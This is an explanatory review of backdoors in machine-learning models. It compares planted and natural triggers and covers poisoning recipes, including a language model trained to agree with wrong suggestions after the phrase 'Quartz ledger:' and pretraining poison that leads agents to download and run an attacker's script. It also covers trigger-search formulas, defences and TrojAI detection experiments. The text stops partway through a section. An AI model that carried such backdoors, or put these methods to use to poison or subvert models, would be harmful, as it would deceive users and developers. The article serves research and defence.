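# Backdoors without poisoned training samples, and what clean control models show

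## What a backdoor is, and what "zero poisoned samples" can mean

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature. Researchers worry about backdoors because few organisations build a model entirely by themselves. Developers train on text and images that strangers put on the web, and users download finished models from public repositories. At either point, someone could add a harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss and only they know how to trigger.

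Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, and much of the research studies how many they need and how a defender might find them. Whether a model can have a working backdoor when nobody has added any doctored examples depends a good deal on what one counts.

### The capital-city example

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor in a small open language model. The model is fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions include a suggestion from the user, which may be wrong. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model should still answer Lima. But some of the training questions begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and their answers are changed to endorse whatever the user suggested. After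 training, the model answers the Peru question with Quito if the phrase is present and Lima if it isn't.

The phrase is the trigger, the input feature that switches the behaviour on. In other models, the trigger may be a patch of pixels, a single word or a fact about the context. The payload is the behaviour that the trigger switches on, which here is agreeing with the user's suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. A poisoned sample is a training sample that an attacker added or altered to install a backdoor, such as a question that starts with the phrase and is paired with a doctored answer.

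Khilar's training set covers 171 capitals with 12 examples each, and 12.5% of the examples carry the trigger. That makes the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned samples, about 256 out of 2,052. The count differs from the share, since the same 256 samples would make up little more than 0.01% of a dataset of two million. This difference became important once experimenters reported that some 250 poisoned documents could be enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. Khilar also mixed in decoys, which are prefixes that share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers. They are meant to expose detection methods that only notice that some prefix was special. They presumably also make the backdoor more specific to the exact trigger, because the model sees similar prefixes without the payload.

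This recipe goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who used it on image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017). They copied a random fraction of the training images, added a trigger to each copy, and gave the copies labels they chose. The trigger could be a few bright pixels in the corner of a handwritten digit or a yellow sticker on a stop sign. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network.

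### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate, or ASR, concerns inputs that contain the trigger:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs on which the model shows the payload}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy concerns inputs that do not:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{untriggered test inputs that the model handles correctly}}{\text{all untriggered test inputs}}$$

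Khilar uses 96 test prompts for each, so a single prompt moves either figure by about one percentage point.

A backdoor needs both high ASR and high clean accuracy, because either one alone is easy to get. A model that gives in to every suggestion, with or without the phrase, has a perfect ASR but no backdoor, and its owner would notice the problem as soon as someone made a wrong suggestion. A model that always names the right capital has perfect clean accuracy but an ASR of zero. Gu and colleagues set the same two requirements for the attacker. In their scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network, checks it on held-out data and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a target. The attacker has to meet that target and still make the network get triggered inputs wrong.

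Gu and colleagues count a network's output on a triggered input as wrong only if it differs from the output of an honestly trained network. The formula for ASR doesn't include this comparison. A small language model may well agree with some wrong suggestions without any poisoning, and each agreement would count towards its ASR.

Researchers also count successes in different ways. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study models that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. They give the model 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and, for their main figures, count the prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once. They do this because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a sensible way to estimate danger, but the figure can be far above the success rate for single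 attempts. If a model produced the payload in 5% of attempts, independently each time, about 81% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts.

### Four meanings of zero

The phrase "zero poisoned samples" can mean any of four things when applied to a backdoor. They differ in who interfered with the model and in what an inspector would find by reading all the training data.

The simplest case is clean data and normal training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, require a dataset without injected samples and a standard training procedure that nobody has manipulated. After training, an attacker takes a copy of the finished model and a small number of ordinary inputs, and searches for one fixed change to the input that makes the model err on most examples while a human would still see the same thing in them. A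 trigger that works on such a model is a natural trigger, whereas a planted trigger is one that someone deliberately installed, by whatever means. In the capital-city setting, nobody would have written "Quartz ledger:" into the data. The attacker would try different phrases on a normally trained model until one happened to make it err.

An inspector of that model's data would find no doctored samples, because there are none. There might be something lopsided about the data all the same. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme on backdoors run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, trace such weaknesses to shortcuts that a model picks up from honest data. Their example is a set of photographs in which cows always stand on grass. The inspector could notice the grass, but nobody put it there in order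 to fool a classifier. (Whether a weakness of this sort deserves the name "backdoor" at all is a matter of dispute.)

"Zero poisoned samples" can also mean that the attacker leaves the data clean and tampers with the training process or the finished model file. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls only which genuine samples reach the model and when. Training proceeds in small batches, and each batch shifts the model's weights a little. The attacker looks for genuine samples whose combined shift resembles the one a poisoned batch would have caused, and feeds those to the model instead. The attacker could do this from the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the storage manager or the software that is supposed to shuffle the data.

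Other attackers skip training and edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe methods that treat a middle layer of a language model as a store of keys and values. The attacker works out which key the trigger produces, finds a value that would lead to the payload, and rewrites the weights so that the key retrieves that value. One such attack uses 15 clean samples and their 15 poisoned counterparts for this calculation. The attacker therefore has poisoned samples, but they never enter the developer's training data. An attacker can also hide a behaviour in the architecture, the design that fixes how the parts of the network connect.

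In all these variants, an inspector could check every sample and label and find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in a log of the order in which the training program read the samples, a comparison of the weights with an earlier copy, or the network's definition. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of their programme because they thought the network's definition was so easy to check. The attacker described by Gu and colleagues could already change the learning settings or even set the weights by hand.

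"Zero poisoned samples" is harder to define when someone chooses the training data carefully but leaves out the trigger, the payload or both. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benign purpose, to let the owner of a dataset check whether another company has trained a language model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and keeps both out of the data. Every training text pushes the model's weights in some direction, so the owner crafts other texts using an optimisation procedure that searches for ones that push the weights in the same direction as the secret pair would. Training on these texts is meant to teach the model to give the secret response to the secret prompt.

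An inspector who searched that corpus for the secret prompt would not find it, but reading the corpus would turn up passages of jumbled words, which an off-the-shelf quality classifier also flags. A backdoor of this kind doesn't require odd-looking text. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both trigger and payload from training data that contains neither, and each sample may look unremarkable when read alone. The jumbled passages are still poisoned samples by the definition above, because somebody added them to install a behaviour. "Zero" refers only to the number of samples that contain the trigger or the payload.

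In the last case, the training data clearly contains poison, but none of it contains the trigger that later works. Hu and colleagues provide a partial example. Their attacker is an outsider who can post documents on the web and hope that a developer's crawler collects them for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. One of their triggers is any file path that includes the word "anthropic", and the payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. They test the finished agent on paths that do not appear in the poison. An inspector would find, for instance, a programmer's note about a routine repair which mentions that a certain path now sets off the download command. The note includes the full payload and a path that is similar, but not identical, to the later trigger.

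Whether this counts as zero poisoned samples depends on how the trigger is defined, because the poison never contains the whole path but contains the word inside it all the time. The capital-city model raises the same difficulty. Khilar considers it plausible that training on one trigger makes close variants work too. If so, some phrase that appears in no sample would also unlock the behaviour, alongside "Quartz ledger:", the variant the attacker chose.

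### The clean control model

A clean control model has the same architecture, training procedure and other data as the poisoned model but no poisoned samples, so the poison is the only systematic difference between the two. For the capital-city backdoor, the control is the same base model fine-tuned on the same questions with honest answers throughout. The most direct way to use a clean model is to give it the same prompts that contain the trigger, as Hu and colleagues do. In practice, the match is often less exact. Khilar trained clean models to calibrate a detector that examines model weights, but used 8 examples per fact where the poisoned models had 12, so the two groups also differ in the amount of training. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned models three times from different random starting points but each clean model only once, so the ordinary variation between clean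 runs is unknown.

Clean control models are relevant to two questions, and the competing views about backdoors without poison depend largely on the answers. The first is whether the poison caused the behaviour or the model would have shown it anyway. A high ASR alone cannot settle this, because the formula does not include a clean model. If the attacker tampered with something other than the samples, the control must leave out that tampering instead. For example, a model trained on data in a rigged order needs a counterpart trained on the same data in random order. With a natural trigger there is no poison to remove, so the suspect model is its own control.

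The other question is whether a detector can tell poisoned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues explain that this is hard because a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and the two can look alike from the outside. A detector that flagged every model would catch every backdoor, so it would seem perfect if tested only on poisoned models. For that reason, about half of the 19,264 models that the programme built for its tests contain no backdoor. Testers can use these to measure the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models that a detector flags.

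## The view that ordinary clean training already leaves usable triggers

Software often has security holes that programmers left by mistake, and an attacker can use them just as well as holes planted on purpose. Tao and colleagues suspected that the same is true of neural networks, in which case an attacker would not need to poison any data. Their 2022 study founded this view.

### A definition that leaves out the attacker

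Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs (functionality). It must assign inputs with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class (exploitability). The same trigger must work on most inputs (trigger uniformity). The trigger must not change what a person would recognise in the input (stable human perception). For example, a sticker meets all four conditions if an otherwise accurate classifier labels most stop signs bearing it as speed limit signs, while people still recognise them as stop signs.

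Three inequalities express the same conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big] \le \eta \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)), y_t)\big] \le \tau \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $y_t$ the attacker's target class. The function $g$ adds the trigger, and $f^{(h)}$ is a human's judgement. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as an answer gets further from the desired one, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds. The middle inequality covers both exploitability and uniformity because a single $g$ must keep the average loss low across all the inputs the attacker wants to change.

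None of this refers to how the trigger came about, so a model can have a backdoor by this definition even if nobody planted one. The definition does depend on a human judge, whom no computer program can consult thousands of times during a search. In practice, Tao and colleagues therefore limit how far the trigger may change the input. For a patch the limit is a number of pixels, and for a colour filter it is a distance between the styles of the two images. (A universal adversarial perturbation, an older attack that adds one fixed change to every image, meets similar conditions but has to be nearly invisible and has no particular target class.)

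### Searching a clean model for a patch

The simplest trigger is a patch that covers part of an image:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the stamped image, and the pattern $\delta$ holds the colours of the patch. The mask $m$ is the same size as the image and determines where the patch goes, with a value between 0 and 1 at each position. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, where it is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the pattern has 0.2 and the mask has 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

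An attacker who poisons the training data chooses $m$ and $\delta$ first and then trains the model to respond to them. With a clean model, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and solves for $m$ and $\delta$. Defenders use the same technique, trigger inversion, to look for planted triggers in suspect models.

The attacker first picks a target class and collects some ordinary images. Tao and colleagues used 300 for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The program stamps a trial patch on each image, runs the model and calculates a total to minimise:

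$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y_t)\big] + \lambda\, k \left(\frac{\lVert m \rVert_0}{\beta}\right)^{b}$$

The first term falls as more of the stamped images move towards the target class. The second term penalizes size. Without it, the easiest solution would be to paste a picture of the target class over the whole image. Here $\lVert m \rVert_0$ is the number of pixels the mask covers, $\beta$ is the largest number allowed, and $\lambda$ and $k$ set how much the penalty matters. Since $b$ is greater than 1, the penalty climbs steeply as the mask grows past $\beta$ pixels. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the mask and the pattern that lower the total, until it stops falling.

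Tao and colleagues then measured the attack success rate on the whole test set, so a patch that worked only on the images used to find it would score low. They accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type.

Text needs an extra step because the program can't try something halfway between two words. The search therefore gives each position in the trigger a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, and adjusts the weights gradually while pushing each set towards a single word.

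### What the search found in 56 models

Tao and colleagues downloaded 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse compiled programs. They report 315 natural backdoors across the 56 models, with at least one in each.

A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels made one of the image classifiers, a standard VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, put 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images in the same class. The patch covered about 1% of each 224 × 224 pixel image. Tao and colleagues show a poisoned ImageNet model whose planted patch covered 4.6%. In a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped its label for 90% of the test reviews. The word expresses no opinion by itself, but it may well appear in film reviews mostly in the phrase "rotten tomatoes".

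Some types of trigger were much easier to find than others. These are averages over 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the most successful trigger of each type in each model:

| Type of trigger | Change to the image | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Half of another image replaces half of the original | 99.95% |
| Invisible | Faint noise covers the whole image | 95.53% |
| Patch | A pattern replaces a small area | 88.31% |
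| Filter | The colours change, as with a photo filter | 67.99% |
| Warping | The image bends slightly | 31.50% |

The composite trigger has the highest rate but is the least convincing evidence. If half of a cat picture shows a dog, a person might also answer "dog", so it's doubtful that human perception stays the same. The patch results are better evidence, since a small patch leaves the rest of the picture in view. Warping mostly failed, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the very specific distortion it requires.

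Three existing scanners, all designed for planted triggers, found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors in the same models. All of these were patches, which means much of the gap between 65 and the new search's 315 comes from the wider range of triggers it covered. The total of 315 also depends on how many target classes the researchers tried. It shows that natural triggers are common in these models, but it doesn't measure how vulnerable any one model is.

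Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones. They could be worse in some respects, because anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the search for a natural trigger, whereas the person who planted a trigger may be the only one who knows it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* draws a similar contrast between natural adversarial examples and backdoors that require a secret key.

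 Only the malicious trainer and a few associates hold the key in that 2022 paper.

Defences made for planted triggers can also miss natural ones. A defence called STRIP lays clean images over each incoming image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it tends to with a planted trigger. When tested against natural patches that worked on every class, STRIP missed at least 20% of the triggered images on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers consist of features the model also uses for ordinary images, so the overlay disturbs them as it does other features.

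### Weaker triggers in models of code

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, repeated this kind of search on language models for programming, looking for variable and function names that would change a model's output. They tested 44 combinations of model, task and target. They found natural triggers in all the tasks, but most were far weaker than those in the earlier study.

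The strongest triggers appeared in defect detection, where a model decides whether a piece of code is faulty. Success rates ran from 2.84% to 73.82%, compared with nearly 100% for planted triggers on the same three architectures. Reese and colleagues saw a similar gap with patches on traffic signs. The 73.82% figure needs some caution because that model, UniXcoder, was right only 65.6% of the time on a task with two possible answers, which barely meets the functionality condition. A classifier this weak probably has many inputs where a small change would flip its answer.

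The triggers did even worse when the models had to write something, so the evidence for strong natural triggers comes mainly from classifiers. Chen and colleagues looked for a name that would make a model write "close" instead of "open" in its summary of a function. Across four such word swaps, the average ASR was 5.40% for StarCoder and 7.10% for DeepSeek-Coder, both with little more than a billion parameters. They also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and searched the copy for triggers. One of these worked on GPT-3.5 12% of the time, and two others failed. Part of the difference between tasks may be that a trigger for a classifier only has to push the input across a boundary, while a trigger for a summary has to make the model write one particular word.

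### Where the triggers come from

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. They built four triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with other architectures trained on the same data. Most worked more than 70% of the time, and the weaker results were around 50%, compared with 10% for random guessing. They also retrained one network with different settings. Smaller batches lowered the success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked about half the time or more.

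This suggests that the models all learned the same misleading details from the data. But the transfer experiment kept the data constant, so it could not show what would happen with different data. Chen and colleagues tested this for code. Their triggers weakened when transferred to a model with another architecture, and also when transferred to a model of the same architecture trained on another programming language. They weakened less when the training data stayed the same.

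To find the words responsible, Chen and colleagues counted how often each word in the code occurred with the target label and marked those that did so unusually often. Each trigger they examined contained at least one marked word. In the code-search trigger `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, it was `filename`. Code with the full trigger appeared on average 31% of the way down the search results. Without `filename`, it appeared 41% of the way down, while removing unmarked words generally made little difference. But a trigger made up of just the five most strongly associated words did only slightly better than random words. The bias in the data seems to supply an essential part of the trigger, but an attacker still has to search for a combination that works.

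If a model has learned to rely on such details, further training might teach it to ignore them. Tao and colleagues tested this with model hardening, which keeps searching for new triggers during training and trains the model to resist them. Hardening helps most against the type of trigger it uses. After they hardened one model against patches, the attack success rate of newly found patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy fell from 93.07% to 91.04%. Composite triggers still worked every time, and a trigger that changed the style of images worked 73.28% of the time, down from 89.87%.

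Chen and colleagues reduced UniXcoder's attack success rate in defect detection from 68.1% to 1.2% by making it unlearn the triggers, with no loss of accuracy. But they tested only triggers they had already found. An attacker could search the repaired model for triggers again, so the fresh search by Tao and colleagues is the more demanding test.

### Spurious correlations in satellite images

Researchers call shortcuts like the grass in the cow photographs spurious correlations. Reese and colleagues give a second example, a model that identifies buildings in aerial images. Schools often have soccer fields and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could build a soccer field on its base so that the model would mistake the base for a school. The field would work as a trigger even though nobody had tampered with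 the training data.

To look for such weaknesses systematically, Reese and colleagues ask how much the error rate changes when one attribute of the image changes and the true class stays the same. They call this the average causal effect:

$$\text{ACE} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z = z),\, Y = y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid do(Z = z'),\, Y = y]$$

$M$ is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. $Y$ is the true class, and $Z$ is an attribute such as the time of day, with $z$ and $z'$ as the two values to compare. The $do$ means setting the attribute while leaving everything else unchanged. Reese and colleagues can't photograph a million sites again at a different hour, so they assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another, which lets them compare the error rates in the existing images.

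A difference between two small groups of images could easily be chance. They therefore divide it by the variation they would expect from chance alone, which gives a two-proportion z-score:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1 - p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

The two groups contain $n$ and $n'$ images and have error rates $p$ and $p'$, and $p^*$ is the error rate across both groups. If the model gets 40% of one group wrong and 30% of the other, the score is about 4.7 with 1,000 images in each group and about 14.8 with 10,000. A high score is strong evidence that the error rates differ, but the difference may be modest.

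Reese and colleagues applied this to a model trained on a dataset of over a million satellite images. The model identified the type of site correctly 67% of the time. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those from the rest of the day, and −15.5 when they compared map zones 36 to 40 with the rest of the world.

The researchers chose these windows because their scores were the most extreme, which makes the effect look larger than it is. For the time of day, they tried windows that began at any hour and lasted from one to 12 hours, 288 in all. If the hour made no difference, the most extreme of 288 scores would still typically be close to 3 in size, so selection alone is unlikely to explain a score of −14.3.

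The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because bases in different parts of the world probably differ in their buildings and surroundings. The map zone may therefore reflect real differences in what the image shows. Reese and colleagues also explain that the model made fewer errors inside the band of map zones, which means that an attacker would want to be outside it, where most places already are. They call the analysis exploratory. It shows how to look for natural triggers in clean data, but the soccer field is a clearer example of how such a trigger would work.

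### Planted triggers as ordinary features

If clean data can produce triggers, a defender may be unable to tell them from planted ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the two can't be distinguished without some assumption about the data or the attack. Many defences treat poisoned samples as outliers. This works if the defender knows what clean data looks like, but nobody has precisely described how ordinary photographs vary.

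They demonstrate this by pasting hats on some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and leaving the label as "cat". A model trained on these pictures tends to answer "cat" when a hat appears on something else. An inspector would find only correctly labelled cats, some wearing hats. An attacker can achieve a similar effect without touching the data, because adding a tennis ball to another picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". The pictures alone don't show that the hat is an attack and the tennis ball is an ordinary feature.

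Existing defences get round this by assuming, for example, that the trigger is small or that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it, as the hat does with size. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They write $g(k)$ for the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

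$$s(k) = g(k + 1) - g(k)$$

To measure this, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as a single class and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more images with the square a model was trained on, the more strongly it assigned that class to other images with the square. Their defence estimates which training examples share the strongest feature and removes them. In a test with 1.5% poisoned samples, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.90% to 85.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.64% to 85.05%.

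The method would remove clean images if a natural feature were the strongest. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because that feature would make a better trigger than the planted one. They assume that $g(0)$ is low, meaning that a trigger doesn't work if no training example contains it. The patch that fooled the VGG16 breaks this assumption, because it worked even though the search created it after training. The tennis ball fits the assumption much better, since the model learned about tennis balls from clean pictures. A defender would have to know where those pictures came from to tell the tennis ball from a planted trigger.

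## The view that triggers found by searching clean models are not backdoors

The patch that fooled the VGG16 network did not exist until Tao and colleagues searched for it. On the opposing view, the network therefore never had a backdoor. It could not have learned to respond to a patch it had never seen, so the search showed only that the network is fragile. Reese and colleagues also avoid the term "natural trojan" ("trojan" is their word for a backdoor) because it implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model, and they prefer "natural vulnerability".

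### Choosing a trigger before or after training

In the capital-city example, Khilar chose the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before training the model. Anyone who wants to know whether the poison worked can try that one phrase on the poisoned model and on a clean control. An attacker who searches a finished model considers many candidates and keeps the best one:

$$t^* = \arg\max_{t \in T}\, \text{ASR}(f, t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{ASR}(f, t^*) \ge \text{ASR}(f, t_0) \ \text{ for every } t_0 \in T$$

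Here $f$ is the model, $T$ is the set of triggers the search may use, $t_0$ is any trigger chosen in advance, and $t^*$ is the trigger the search selects. The inequality holds for both clean and poisoned models because $t^*$ is the best trigger in $T$. A real search may miss the best trigger, but it still reports the best of the many it considered.

Suppose one phrase in 10,000 happens to make a clean capital-city model accept wrong suggestions. A phrase chosen in advance would almost certainly fail, but a search through 100,000 phrases would find about ten that work, even though training taught the model nothing about them. Searches that use the model's gradients are far more efficient than trying phrases at random, so they can find much rarer triggers.

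Tests on new images by Tao and colleagues showed that the high ASR of a searched trigger is genuine. But a searched trigger can work just because there was a weak spot somewhere among the candidates, whereas if a trigger chosen in advance works nearly every time, the most likely explanation is that training taught the model to respond to it. To find out whether poisoning made a difference, a tester would have to run the same search on clean and poisoned models.

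### Universal perturbations and universal triggers

For images, fragility of this kind already had an older name, the universal adversarial perturbation. Formally, it is a pattern $v$ such that

$$f(x + v) \ne f(x) \ \text{ for most } x, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The model's answer changes on most images $x$, while no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, which is too small for people to notice.

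Tao and colleagues reply that natural backdoors cover more than this, including attacks with a chosen target, visible changes, and triggers that do not act on pixels directly. To demonstrate the last kind, they converted images into frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to a picture, and searched for a trigger there. The trigger they found looks like raindrops or ripples on water. On average across 20 models, it made the model assign 89.40% of images to the chosen class. They also cite earlier studies in which training models to resist small perturbations did little to remove backdoor vulnerabilities.

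These differences concern the form of the change, not whether the model learned it, and most of them disappear for text. Universal adversarial triggers, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2019, are words that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. They have a target and are visible to anyone. The word "tomatoes", which flipped the model's answer on 90% of film reviews, fits this description and the definition of a natural backdoor equally well.

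Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe how the search for such triggers works. It starts with filler, such as "the the the", and replaces one word at a time. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The search calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the current word, averages it over a batch of inputs, and looks for the replacement $e'$ that should lower the loss the most:

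$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}}\; (e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

$\mathcal{V}$ contains the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. The formula gives only an estimate, so the search keeps several promising candidates at each position. The procedure does not require a poisoned model.

Many of the triggers that Tao and colleagues found by searching transferred to other networks, so not all searched triggers are accidents of one network. A film-review classifier may well have learned to associate "tomatoes" with an opinion, even though nobody trained it to use the word as a trigger. A searched trigger can therefore exploit something the model learned, but its attack success rate doesn't show how much of its success comes from what the model learned and how much from the search.

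### The TrojAI traffic-sign experiment

The US programme that Reese and colleagues describe is TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in 2019. Work began in 2020, and a second phase from 2022 added backdoor removal. Outside teams built detectors, and separate test teams built clean and poisoned models to test them on in successive rounds. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations use other developers' models without seeing the training data. Trigger inversion was arguably its most successful detection method.

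If a patch works on a clean model like a planted trigger, trigger inversion may find it and the detector may raise a false alarm. Reese and colleagues therefore ran the same search on clean and poisoned models from round 11, whose test set included 108 clean models. The models classify traffic signs against background scenes. The planted triggers were small polygons on the sign or colour filters over the image.

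The experimenters wanted patches that resembled the polygons. The original program for making the images placed triggers by trial and error and added effects such as rain and fog, which a gradient search can't work through. They built a substitute that produces nearly identical images and allows the search to adjust the patch. The search then looked for a patch that made the model misclassify signs of one randomly chosen class, and do so consistently. They tried two positions and three sizes, with five random starting points for each model, and recorded the median and the maximum ASR:

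| Position | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background, top right corner | 48 pixels | Consistently high ASR |
| Background, top right corner | 32 pixels | Slightly lower, with more variation between models |
| Background, top right corner | 16 pixels | Median usually below 20%, but high for some models |
| On the sign | 50–75% of its area | Similar to the largest background patch, with more variation |
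| On the sign | 35–50% of its area | Lower, with more variation |
| On the sign | 5–15% of its area | Higher on average than the smallest background patch |

The images are 256 pixels wide, so even the largest background patch covers only about 3.5% of the picture. But the model may classify the patch as if it were the main sign in the scene, whereas a small sticker changes how the model classifies the real sign. The smallest patches on the sign are the closest match for the planted polygons.

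Clean and poisoned models gave broadly similar results, with a slightly lower average ASR in the poisoned ones. The main exception was that some small and medium patches on the sign reached a high ASR only in poisoned models. Reese and colleagues examined the small patches on the sign that worked more than 80% of the time in poisoned models. When the attacker had planted a trigger for the class of sign under attack, 73% of these patches sent the signs to the same wrong class as the planted trigger. When the attacker had not, 18% sent the signs to a class that another planted trigger used. Most of the rediscovered triggers looked like the originals, but one patch had the same effect as a planted colour filter and looked nothing like one.

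Reese and colleagues then removed every patch that shared its starting class or its target class with a planted trigger. The ASRs of the remaining patches had similar distributions in clean and poisoned models for every size and position. This is good evidence that poisoning added specific new triggers and otherwise left the models about as fragile as before. The filter is rather broad, since it would also remove any natural patch that happened to share a class with a planted trigger.

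#### Control patches

A patch might fool a model just by hiding part of the sign. To test this, Reese and colleagues replaced the optimised patterns with plain black, random noise or a traffic sign that the model had never learned. In the background, black and noise had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did much worse than an optimised patch. All three were more effective on the sign, where black worked best, presumably because it covered useful detail. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10%, though black exceeded this on some models. The optimised patch was the most effective in every case, so most of the effect of a small patch comes from the search.

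Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The programme's triggers worked almost every time, and natural patches of a similar form were weaker. Their final summary suggests that no comparable patch exceeded 80%, but as worded, this contradicts their own account of the rediscovered triggers, so 80% is not a reliable upper limit. They still warn that natural patches can reach worrying success rates.

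The contrast with the 88.31% average for patches on CIFAR-10 is smaller than it looks. That average used the most successful patch in each model, and those patches did not have to work on a sign in simulated rain and fog. Some round 11 models were also trained against adversarial attacks, although that training targeted faint changes to the whole image. The test teams also chose to make the planted triggers strong because they wanted them to be reliable.

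### Triggers that nobody planted in poisoned models

Poisoning can also create triggers that the attacker did not choose. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, looked for them without using the original trigger or the training data. They first made the classifier less sensitive to small changes, by adding random noise to an image many times, cleaning up each copy with another network and taking the most common answer:

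$$f^{\text{smoothed}}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(D(x + \delta)) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

$D$ is the network that removes the noise $\delta$, and $c$ is a class. A program then altered test images until this smoothed classifier misclassified them. In poisoned models, the alterations often contained patches of strong colour. A person chose one of these patches, cropped it or made a plain patch of the same colour, and pasted the result onto other images.

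On one poisoned classifier with five classes, the best of these patches had an attack success rate of 89.20%, compared with 72.60% for the planted trigger. Five volunteers also used the method on a sample of 50 TrojAI classifiers, some clean and some poisoned. Their patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. Random crops from the altered images worked 8% of the time on poisoned models and 3% on clean ones.

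These triggers are hard to classify as either planted or natural. People found them by searching after training, but the clean controls show that the poison made them possible. A trigger found by searching can therefore reflect what a model learned.

The 6% figure doesn't mean that clean models lack natural triggers, either. Sun and colleagues extracted patches from a few altered images, whereas Tao and colleagues adjusted each patch directly to mislead the model on many images at once. A stronger search will find more triggers in a clean model, so the result is meaningful only when compared with that of the same search on a poisoned model. Sun and colleagues also point out that any triggered image the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error. We can't tell from the error alone whether somebody planted the trigger.

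### Two competitions on language models

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether entrants could recover planted triggers from language models. Entrants received a Pythia model that produced 100 target strings, each in response to ten triggers. They were given all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. Maloyan and colleagues worked on the smaller of the competition's two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

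The organisers scored two things. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured how closely the model's output matched the target when an entrant's trigger was the prompt. Recall measured how closely the entrant's triggers resembled the planted ones:

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\, \max_{g \in G}\, \text{BLEU}(g, p_j)$$

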